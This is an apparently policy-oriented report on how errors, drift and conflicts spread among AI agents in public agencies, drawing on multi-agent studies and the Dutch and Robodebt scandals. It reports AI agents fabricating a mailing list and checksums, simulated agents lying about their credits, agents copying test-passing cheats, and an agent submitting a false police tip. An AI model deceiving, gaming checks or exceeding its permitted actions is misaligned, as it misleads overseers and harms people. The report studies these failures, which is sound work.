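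The benefit office shouldn't expect its later agents to correct as many errors as Barrak's did. Barrak's later agents all saw the whole question and could solve it again, but an eligibility agent that never receives the application can't redo the intake agent's work.

Barrak also credits structured handoffs with large gains, up to 36 percentage points for three Claude agents on the programming questions. The handoffs can't explain most of that gain, because Claude was wrong on 46% of these questions when it worked alone and on only 4% as planner, before any handoff. Something else, perhaps the instructions, must have differed. On the logic questions, where the first agent's error rate changed little, the gain averaged 1.6 points. The better argument for requiring certain fields in a handoff is that ordinary software can check them.

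### Failures that come from the design

The arithmetic counts only the mistakes of individual agents, but a system can fail even when each agent does what its instructions require. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 150 traces closely and derived 14 types of failure from them. They then built a collection of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks, using a language model whose labels matched those of experts 94% of the time. The 14 types fall into three groups:

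- System design, such as badly specified roles or tasks.
- Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.
- Verification, such as stopping without an adequate check of the result.

According to Reid and colleagues' account of the study, about one in three failures was a misalignment between agents. Better handoffs alone would therefore not prevent most failures. Because the figure is a share of failures, it doesn't show how often a well-built system would fail.

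Newer agents still fail in these ways. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the taxonomy to agents that can consult a stronger model, and finds that verification failures remain common on software repair tasks. On these tasks, agents also often ignored the stronger model's advice, a problem introduced by the consultations.

### When extra agents help

Dividing a task can still be worthwhile if the gain outweighs the overhead of coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares one agent with four multi-agent designs. In the first, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. The second had an orchestrator, the third had agents debate as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with debate. Every design had the same computing budget. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and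 the current one covers 260 on six.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% because separate agents could examine regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, all four designs did worse than a single agent. Independent agents did worst, with success falling from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average across all six benchmarks and four designs, using several agents reduced performance by 0.3%.

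People often quote two other numbers from the paper, error factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues define these factors as a measure of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which they estimate from the text the agents generate. The factors are easy to misread as how many times more often a system goes wrong, and the paper's own summary makes this more likely by describing them as errors that cascade to the final output.

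The increase in failed tasks is much smaller. Kim and colleagues say multi-agent systems fail roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On average, the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and the independent agents on 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. With an orchestrator, the ratio was 1.01. The factor of 17.2 cannot apply to failure rates, because multiplying the single agent's rate by it would give far more than 100%. None of the four designs is a chain like the benefit office's, so neither set of factors can replace the calculation above.

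The paper also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the effect is no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues account for the results coming from only six benchmarks.

Some of these findings are out of date. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and its 40% error rate as a planner is a poor guide to how the models a government would buy now would perform. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. They also tested three newer models on web research. With GPT-5.2, independent agents still did worse than a single agent, but with Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash they did slightly better. The combined design was not the best for any of the three models, although the researchers' formula had predicted it would be the best for all of them.

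The tendency to copy wrong inputs has lasted longer. Gong and colleagues found it in September 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.4 as a sender. More accurate senders made fewer mistakes, but receivers still adopted the remaining ones. The experiment did not use the strongest commercial models as receivers, and those could adopt mistakes less often.

### When to use one agent or ordinary software

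A public body should use ordinary software for any step that a complete rule can settle. If the application form fixes the order of day and month, a short program can read the date and apply the six-month condition the same way every time. A coding mistake could affect many claimants, but the office could correct it in one place. If a step needs a language model but the sequence of steps never changes, Reid and colleagues suggest a workflow, in which a program calls the model at set points and no agent chooses what to do next.

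When work needs judgement and each step depends on the previous one, a single agent with the whole file is the better starting point. With the figures used here, a single agent is more accurate than the unchecked chain of five if it gets more than 90.4% of cases right. In Barrak's study, Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the examination questions correctly, and three Gemini agents in a row answered 93.5%. According to Barrak, the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model.

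Using several agents makes more sense when a task has large, separate parts. In a major procurement, for example, one agent could examine the bidders' accounts while another checks their technical proposals. The public body should still compare this arrangement with a single agent on the same files and at the same cost, because with a stronger model a single agent may now do as well.

Deciding a benefit claim is mostly sequential. The office would probably do better with software for the dates and thresholds, one agent to assess the medical evidence against the conditions, and a separate final check that opens the original documents. If that arrangement got 95% of cases right before the check and the check again caught 60% of the errors, about 2,000 wrong outcomes would remain each month instead of 3,800. The 95% is an assumption that the office would have to test on its own files.

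## What changes when agents run for weeks or months

When an office runs its agents for months, material from one case carries over to the next through the agents' stored memories, the files they share and the past decisions they look up. The standard the agents apply can then shift even though nobody has changed a rule. Drift is the gradual movement of agents' working goals, standards or shared beliefs away from the truth or from what their principal specified. Reid and colleagues point out that drift, unlike an error passed down a chain or a wrong vote, doesn't require an initial mistake or a moment of decision. Every agent can reason correctly from the material it has while that material changes.

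### How one month's decisions become the next month's standard

Suppose the benefit office's guidance says that people who can't walk more than 50 metres qualify. To treat like cases alike, the designers let the eligibility agent look up similar decisions from the previous month. In January the agent refuses a woman who can walk only 49 metres, because she has not proved her residence. The stored summary omits the reason and reads "49 metres, refused", so in February the agent treats 49 metres as too far to qualify. If omissions like this lower the limit by a metre each month, it will be 38 metres by the following January. The office will then refuse a man who can walk only 45 metres, although he would have received the benefit a year earlier.

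Officials comparing decisions from one month to the next would see almost no change. They would have to compare decisions made a year apart to notice a difference, and few offices have a reason to do that when the rules are the same.

How far the limit moves depends on how much weight the agent gives to precedent. Suppose each month's limit combines last month's limit, with weight w, and the written 50 metres, with weight 1 − w, and then slips by b metres. It eventually settles at

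50 − b/(1 − w).

With a slip of one metre, the limit settles at 48 metres if the two weights are equal and at 40 metres if precedent has a weight of 0.9. If the agent relies on precedent alone, the limit never settles. No real agent follows this formula, but the same logic applies to any standard that an agent infers partly from its own output. A small, constant error in such a standard stays small only if the agent keeps referring to something fixed.

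Repeated summarising weakens agents' own memories as well as their handoffs. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent often catches a false note within a session by checking its action log, but a later agent may receive only the conclusion.

Agents can also adapt to one another. The eligibility agent might return every file that lacks a walking distance, so the medical evidence agent starts to estimate one when the doctor gave none. The eligibility agent then finds a distance in every file and relies on it more. The agents work together more smoothly, but the office is now deciding claims using distances that no doctor wrote.

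### The search for an invented contact list

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs a public experiment called the AI Village. Its agents come from several companies, share a group chat and files, and keep memories from day to day. In mid-2025, four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organising an event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

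All four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although several people told them that it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. According to AI Digest's timeline, o3 reported checksums, the codes that identify a file's exact contents, for files that weren't there. Reid and colleagues estimate that the episode took up more than eight hours of each agent's time.

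The corrections probably failed because they arrived as chat messages, while the file and the agents' memories stayed in place. Using models from different companies did not prevent the problem either. In the benefit office, an empty file named "Revised mobility guidance, March" could have a similar effect.

This is one incident with models from 2025, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. Conformity tests can't show this either because, as Reid and colleagues note, they measure how readily an agent gives up a correct answer, not how hard it is to correct the agent afterwards.

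### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, is the longest controlled comparison. It ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept diaries and records of their relationships, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. They had to earn and spend credits to stay alive. Written rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced them.

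Four of the five towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models. The crime counts for the Grok, Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
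|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 |

The Claude town was peaceful, but it had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed it still had some. The town's agents also cast 98% of their votes in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on Akkil and colleagues' scale.

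In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The Grok figures support this better than the Claude figures, since one Claude agent committed all three crimes.

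The agents in the mixed town also came to share a false belief, much like the one about the AI Village's contact list. They voted to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall's record marked the proposal as implemented. No new agent appeared, but the survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. A benefit office could make the same mistake if its agents treated "payment approved" as proof that a payment had gone out.

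Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but they report only one representative run of each. The runs show that identical rules can lead to very different conduct, and that the towns began to diverge within a week. They are not enough to rank suppliers or predict how often a given failure would occur. The company designed the town, chose the measures and selected the runs. The models were also cheap versions, and newer ones have since replaced them as the most advanced.

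### Enforcing the rules

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's published prompts and logs and added enforcement. They ran 79 simulations of two or three simulated days, all with ten agents on a later Grok model. In three runs under identical conditions without enforcement, between 2 and 7 agents survived and there were between 0 and 33 crimes. This variation is a good reason for caution about any single run of the original.

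Preventing crimes worked much better than punishing them. When software blocked every attempt to use the tools for committing crimes, no crimes occurred. In one study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs with no enforcement, and 267 and 260 under two systems of reports and sanctions. Few victims reported anything, because they had to go to the police station to do so. When agents could report from anywhere, 92% of reports were proved using a signed record of every action, compared with 42% using witnesses alone, and there were 118 crimes with the record, compared with 154 without it. Punished agents still typically offended again within one simulated hour.

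Most of that behaviour came from one agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict". Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the last comparison, so the experiment mainly shows that sanctions did not deter an agent whose instructions favoured conflict. The comparison in the mixed town is also weaker because Anchor ran on Gemini there. None of the Grok agents had its profile, which may explain part of the fall in Grok's crime rate. It can't explain the whole fall if crime was widespread in the original Grok town, where at least one other agent broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions.

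Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a platform run by one of three organisations. When they programmed the host to cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When each organisation checked every action for itself, none of the same cheating worked. The researchers designed the checking system themselves, although they registered their studies in advance and reported every run.

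The most useful finding for a public office is that recording every action made no clear difference until something acted on the records. Prevention is also limited to what software can detect. Software can refuse a payment that lacks an official's approval, but not a slightly stricter reading of "unable to walk", which is the kind of change that drift produces.

### Agents that write their own laws

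Drift may also come from rules that agents adopt openly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a simulated fishery and let them write laws as short programs. Software tested each proposed law on a copy of the fishery and showed voters a preview of the results. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Rehm used eight models from four suppliers and ran 40 games of up to 12 rounds in each main condition.

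When fish were plentiful, 75% of the groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those that could not. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the fishery shrank until it could not feed all five members, only 2.5% of the groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving, and none of the others did. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member, which would have reduced demand, but then voted them down.

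Rehm then varied when one expulsion law from a game would take effect. Agents approved it on 8.3% of ballots when the preview showed which member would be expelled, and on 54.7% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Showing agents the full program did not close the gap. Most agents had understood the law, since about two thirds of their written reasons mentioned the expulsion when they read the usual summary, and 80% did when they read the program.

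An office's agents might similarly adopt a rule to close claims with old medical evidence whenever the backlog exceeds 20,000 files. A preview run in a quiet month would show no effect on anyone. If the backlog passed 20,000 a year later, the office would start closing claims under a rule that no official remembered approving. Such a rule is a policy choice, so it should require an official's approval, and the official should first test it on a simulated backlog.

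### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

A shared record of past work can spread bad methods as well as wrong facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, most of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

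In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, before the record held any submissions, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

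Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted.

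Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that saw only their neighbours' work. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But the cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and agents had no honest way to pass the task. Agents in an office where honest work normally passes would have less reason to copy a shortcut.

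The benefit office could create similar conditions by accident. Suppose its software requires a doctor's document but checks only that the field is filled. If a claimant has no such document and an agent enters the application form instead, the software will accept the file, which then becomes an example for every agent that looks up past cases.

### Losing track of the facts of a case

Long-running work also requires an agent to keep an accurate picture of a changing situation. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) tested this with single agents on three kinds of puzzle, comparing each agent's record of the situation with the actual situation at every step. In the main puzzle, which involved moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer test put the boundary between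 success and failure at about 14 things, and for GPT-4o mini it was about 19.

In failed runs near the boundary, the agent's picture of the puzzle usually went wrong before its actions did. This happened in 71% to 78% of those runs, depending on the puzzle and model, with a median gap of two steps. The actions went wrong first in at most 3%. Checking an agent's record of a case could therefore catch some failures before the agent acts.

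Song and Cai chose the main puzzle partly because success on it dropped steeply in a pilot, though success also fell sharply on the other two puzzles. The models were small or old, and the main tests allowed only 40 steps. Stronger models would probably handle more, so the number 14 is of no use to a benefit office. The shape of the decline matters more, because it suggests that a pilot on simple claims may be a poor guide to how agents will handle a claimant with four conditions, three doctors and two earlier appeals.

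### From simulated towns to public offices

The towns' crime counts and death rates have no counterpart in public administration, because a benefit office's agents don't need to earn credits to survive and no sensible designer would give one a profile that encourages conflict. None of these experiments measured whether agents decide similar cases the same way months apart. The change from 50 metres to 38 is an inference from how such systems store and reuse their work, and nobody has measured how fast it would happen in a real office.

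The mechanisms in these studies carry over to public offices better than the rates do, because offices commonly have shared records, automated checks that accept work, and rules whose effects come later. Vaid's experiments are the closest match, because they changed one feature of the record at a time and used recent models. The simulated towns are more useful as a warning that testing a model alone for an hour won't show how a group of agents behaves after a week.

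### Checks against outside facts

Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking the facts, terms and standards that agents rely on against a source outside the system. They also recommend marking which files agents generated and which someone has verified. Either measure could have exposed the AI Village's empty file. In Emergence World, a language model flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town, but the credit ledger and other records confirmed only 12. Some of the flagged statements were true reports of theft or arson.

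This kind of check suits facts such as dates, addresses and payments. It is harder to apply to a standard, because no register lists how disabled someone must be to count as "unable to walk". The nearest outside source is appeal tribunal decisions, which arrive late and cover only people who appealed. The office should still add successful appeals to its store of precedents, since otherwise the agents keep learning from refusals that a tribunal has overturned.

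When a check finds an error, telling the agents may not be enough. The office should remove the false file or decision from everything the agents can read, and keep a copy for auditors. Removal is likely to help, but this is unproven. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading.

### Re-running old cases

The most direct test for drift is to give the agents old cases again. The office could set aside 1,000 closed files, have officials confirm the right answers, and run the files through the system every month. Agents may answer the same file differently even on the same day. If that happens in 1% of files, about 10 answers will change by chance. Drift that affects another 2% would raise the number to about 30, which is easy to see. With only 100 files, the numbers would be about one and three, which are hard to tell apart.

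Several details determine whether the test works:

- The agents must not be able to find the original decisions. Otherwise they may copy the old answers, and the system will look perfectly consistent.
- The test must use the memories and precedents that the agents use for real claims, but its results must not enter them.
- Dates have to move forward with the test, so that a condition that had lasted seven months still has.
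- When the law changes, officials must update the answers.

The office can also measure the limit the agents are applying directly, by giving them copies of one file that differ only in how far the claimant can walk, from 30 to 60 metres. The limit is the distance at which the agents switch from granting the claim to refusing it. Ordinary files might contain too few borderline claims to reveal a small change in the limit.

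If answers have changed, the office should repeat the test with the memories and precedents removed. If the old answers return, the stored material is the likely cause. Otherwise, officials should check the model, the instructions and the other software. Under severe scarcity in Rehm's experiment, agents accepted their own expulsion on 91% of ballots after a sentence about duty to the community, and on 2.5% after one about self-interest. Because such a small edit can change answers, the office should run the test after every update as well as every month.

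The test measures consistency, and the answers that officials confirmed may be wrong. It is still probably the best of these checks for a public body, because it detects a change in the standard even when nobody knows the cause.

### Expiry dates on an agent's authority

An office can also have an agent's authority to decide claims expire after, say, three months unless an official renews it. Reid and colleagues propose time limits for the narrower purpose of stopping agents that keep running after the agent that started them has shut down. They also recommend checking authority at each important action as well as at the start of a task. In the benefit office, the payment system could reject any decision from an agent whose authority had expired. This kind of prevention worked in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations.

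Restarting the agents at the same time would remove some accumulated habits. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But a restart does little if the new agents read the same store of precedents, and clearing everything would erase useful knowledge, such as which hospitals send their reports late.

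An expiry date is useful mainly because a named official has to decide whether the agents should carry on. That official should see the results of the re-run test first. The date doesn't itself detect failures, and three months is too long to catch one that develops in a week, so the monthly tests would have to continue in between. The office also needs a realistic alternative, such as an earlier version of the system that has passed the test. Without one, the official would have little choice but to renew, because 100,000 cases arrive each month and there would be nobody else to decide them.

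## When the systems of different agencies act on each other

Public bodies exchange addresses, incomes and suspicions of fraud every day. The body that receives such a record usually acts on it without checking, although it might have asked a member of the public for proof of the same information. An office that finds a false file can remove it from everything its own agents read, but not from the records of another agency that has already copied it. One organisation can trace an error from agent to agent within its own system, but when the error spreads between agencies, often nobody has authority over all the systems it passed through.

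The main evidence comes from older automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia, none of which used AI agents. These cases show what happens to people when agencies rely on each other's records, but not how often AI agents would make the same mistakes.

### One entry in the Dutch civil registry

Dutch municipalities maintain a national registry of residents and their addresses, and the law generally requires other public bodies to use its entries. People therefore don't have to report a move to each office separately, but a change to one entry can alter decisions at many of them. In *The digital cage*, Peeters and Widlak (2018) studied how the registry's data-sharing system shuts people out of services. Nouws (2022) uses their term "digital cage" for rigid algorithms and data systems that lead to "automation creating its own reality".

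NLUUG's *The Digital Cage*, the summary of a talk by Widlak, describes Esther, a model citizen whose job often takes her abroad. Because of these absences, she loses her parking permit, her right to vote and nearly everything else. In a case like hers, the municipality changes one entry to show that she has left the country, and software passes the change to other public bodies. Each then applies its own rule, such as one that only residents may hold a permit. The municipality could prevent the damage by contacting her before it changes the entry. The parking office could also ask her before it withdraws the permit, but it has an official record of her departure and no reason to doubt it.

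Suppose the entry was wrong and Esther persuades the municipality to correct it after three months. By then the parking office may have fined her, and the deadline for contesting the fine may have passed. She may have missed an election. A benefit may restart from the date of the correction, leaving three months unpaid. Different bodies make these decisions, and a body that has closed its file won't reopen it unless somebody tells it to. According to the NLUUG summary, the government has lost track of who uses the data and doesn't know what effects an error in it has.

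Corrections can fail often even if each agency is fairly reliable. If five agencies have relied on a wrong entry, and each has an independent 90% chance of noticing the correction and reversing its decision, only 59% of affected people will have all five decisions reversed. With ten agencies, the figure is 35%.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, suspicion from one decision carried over into the next. The tax administration, which also paid the benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. It used a risk score to choose which claims to check. Dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry.

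Officials then looked for defects in the selected files. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small defect. A mother who had received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. The administration also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and generally refused them an affordable payment plan. An official who saw that label did not need to check whether the parent had cheated.

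*Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) uses the scandal to examine how people lose benefits through the data systems that connect public bodies, as well as through deliberate policy. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe) analyses the scandal with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in how parts work together.

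Software was only part of the problem, which several institutions could have stopped. The inquiry blamed parliament for approving poor laws and then failing to correct them, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). It also found that the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", so better data exchange would not have helped parents whose appeals ended there.

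The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, after the scandal had brought at least 26,000 families close to bankruptcy, according to Jacobin's *The Dutch Government’s Benefits Scandal Is Rooted in Stigma Against Welfare Recipients* (2021). An election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it.

### How averaging created debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) could create a debt from a correct tax record. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with income data from the tax office. The tax data gave a total for the year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight.

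The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department dealt with this mismatch. Its system averaged the year's pay over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

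Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in ten fortnights and spends the other 16 on benefits with no earnings, which she reports correctly.

| Fortnights | Real earnings in each | Averaged earnings in each | Earnings she seems to have hidden in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in work, no benefit | $2,600 | $1,000 | none |
| 16 on benefit | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The yearly total is right, but the averaged figure is wrong for all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden 16,000 dollars. Under a simplified version of the real rules, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight, the department would claim 450 dollars for each of the 16 fortnights, or 7,200 dollars in total.

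The result also depended on the employer's dates. According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the department often averaged income over the period the employer had stated, which was not always the full year. If the woman's employer had stated the ten fortnights correctly, the average would have been 2,600 dollars and she would have owed nothing.

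Correcting the tax record would not have helped her if the employer had given only a yearly figure, because that figure was accurate. Reid and colleagues call it semantic divergence when agents from different organisations use the same word with different meanings. "Income" had this problem long before agencies used AI agents, since the tax office meant a year's total and the welfare department needed a fortnight's.

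The averaging assumption suited benefit recipients badly. Three quarters of those affected were receiving Newstart, for unemployed people, or Youth Allowance. Only 20% to 40% of people on these benefits had earnings while receiving them, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Anyone who had worked at another time of the year could therefore appear to have hidden earnings. The department also pursued debts going back to 2010–11, so people might need payslips that were more than five years old. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

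### Who could have stopped Robodebt, and who answered for it

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. After public criticism, the Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme followed the law. That conclusion was wrong, partly because a senior official had misled the investigation, but other people relied on it. The scheme, which the department had paused, then resumed.

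Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The department stopped relying on averaging alone that November. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging.

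The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for the proposal in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. The forums questioned and judged the officials, but only years after most of the harm.

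### What carries over to AI agents

The problems that don't depend on how the software works are the most likely to recur. One agency trusts a record because another agency supplied it, the two agencies use the same word to mean different things, and the person affected has to prove the result wrong.

An agent could do better than the Robodebt software by noticing that the woman had reported no earnings for 16 fortnights in a row, asking her employer for dates and dropping the case. But it might also write "probably under-reported earnings", and another agency's agent could then leave out "probably" when it summarised the file.

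Agents' mistakes could also be harder to correct in bulk. Robodebt applied the same method to everyone, so the government could identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together. An agent may go wrong for different reasons in different files, and the government would then have to find the affected people case by case.

### Three levels of control

Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by the minimum common governance that any two interacting agents share. The examples here are invented.

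| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | Who can undo a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The benefit office's five agents | The office |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a mediator such as a shared platform | The benefit office's agent requests earnings from the tax office's agent | Each organisation, for its own decisions |
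| Open environments | No central body | An unknown agent fills in a public form | The recipient, if it notices |

An "organisation" can be a single department or team, so agents from two agencies of the same government would normally be under federated governance. The UAE's FedAI platform would probably put many federal bodies in this tier. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries' regulators follow shared international rules.

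Federated governance makes errors harder to trace and reverse. When two organisations' agents interact, neither organisation can by default inspect the other's agents or combine the two sets of logs. Once an agent has sent data or made a binding commitment, its organisation can't undo that without cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which work much more slowly than the agents. Governments have one advantage over businesses here, because a legislature can impose the same correction rules on every agency.

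An office can also misjudge which tier it is in. If claimants use their own agents to complete the benefit office's online form, the office is dealing with agents it doesn't control, even though it designed the form for people.

### When two agencies' agents have different targets

Agents can work against each other even when the data contains no errors. In GovInsider's *The next AI risk may emerge between agents, not inside them* (2026), Benjamin Chua of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents interpret the same objective differently, from conflict, in which they have legitimate but competing goals. His example of conflict is a customer-service agent that tries to resolve complaints and a revenue-protection agent told not to issue refunds above a certain amount.

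Suppose the benefit office's complaints agent has a target for resolving complaints, and the treasury's recovery agent has one for collecting old debts. A man complains that the government took 600 dollars from him for a debt he disputes. The complaints agent refunds it. Because the debt is still open, the recovery agent takes the money again, and the man complains again. If each round takes 12 days, after 60 days the office has resolved five complaints and the treasury has recovered 3,000 dollars. Both agencies appear to be meeting their targets, but the man still doesn't have his 600 dollars.

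More capable agents would not necessarily solve this, since both are following their instructions. Someone has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether a refund takes priority while a debt is in dispute. Ordinary software could freeze any payment that the agencies had reversed twice and send the case to an official, but few officials have authority over both a benefit office and a treasury.

Agencies can fail to coordinate even when they want the same result. The GovInsider article describes a fallen tree that is one agency's responsibility, while a second agency handles the blocked road and a third clears the surrounding area. AI could speed up each agency's work without making the overall response better coordinated. Agencies also can't coordinate AI agents they don't know they have. The article quotes a figure from the software company ServiceNow that 82% of organisations had discovered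 AI agents their IT teams did not know about, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is because ServiceNow sells tools for managing such systems.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in an open environment sent an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the agent to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although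 the website had not given a description.

The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

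Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action by its models. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

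This case shows how much a public body may depend on an outside company to discover a false record, though it involved one agent in a test and is not evidence about how groups of agents behave. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic could not remove it from police records itself. If the tip had reached investigators, they might have added it to the case file, and an agent summarising the file later could have treated it as a witness statement. People also send false tips, but an agent that visits websites automatically could send far more of them.

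### A shared duty to correct mistakes

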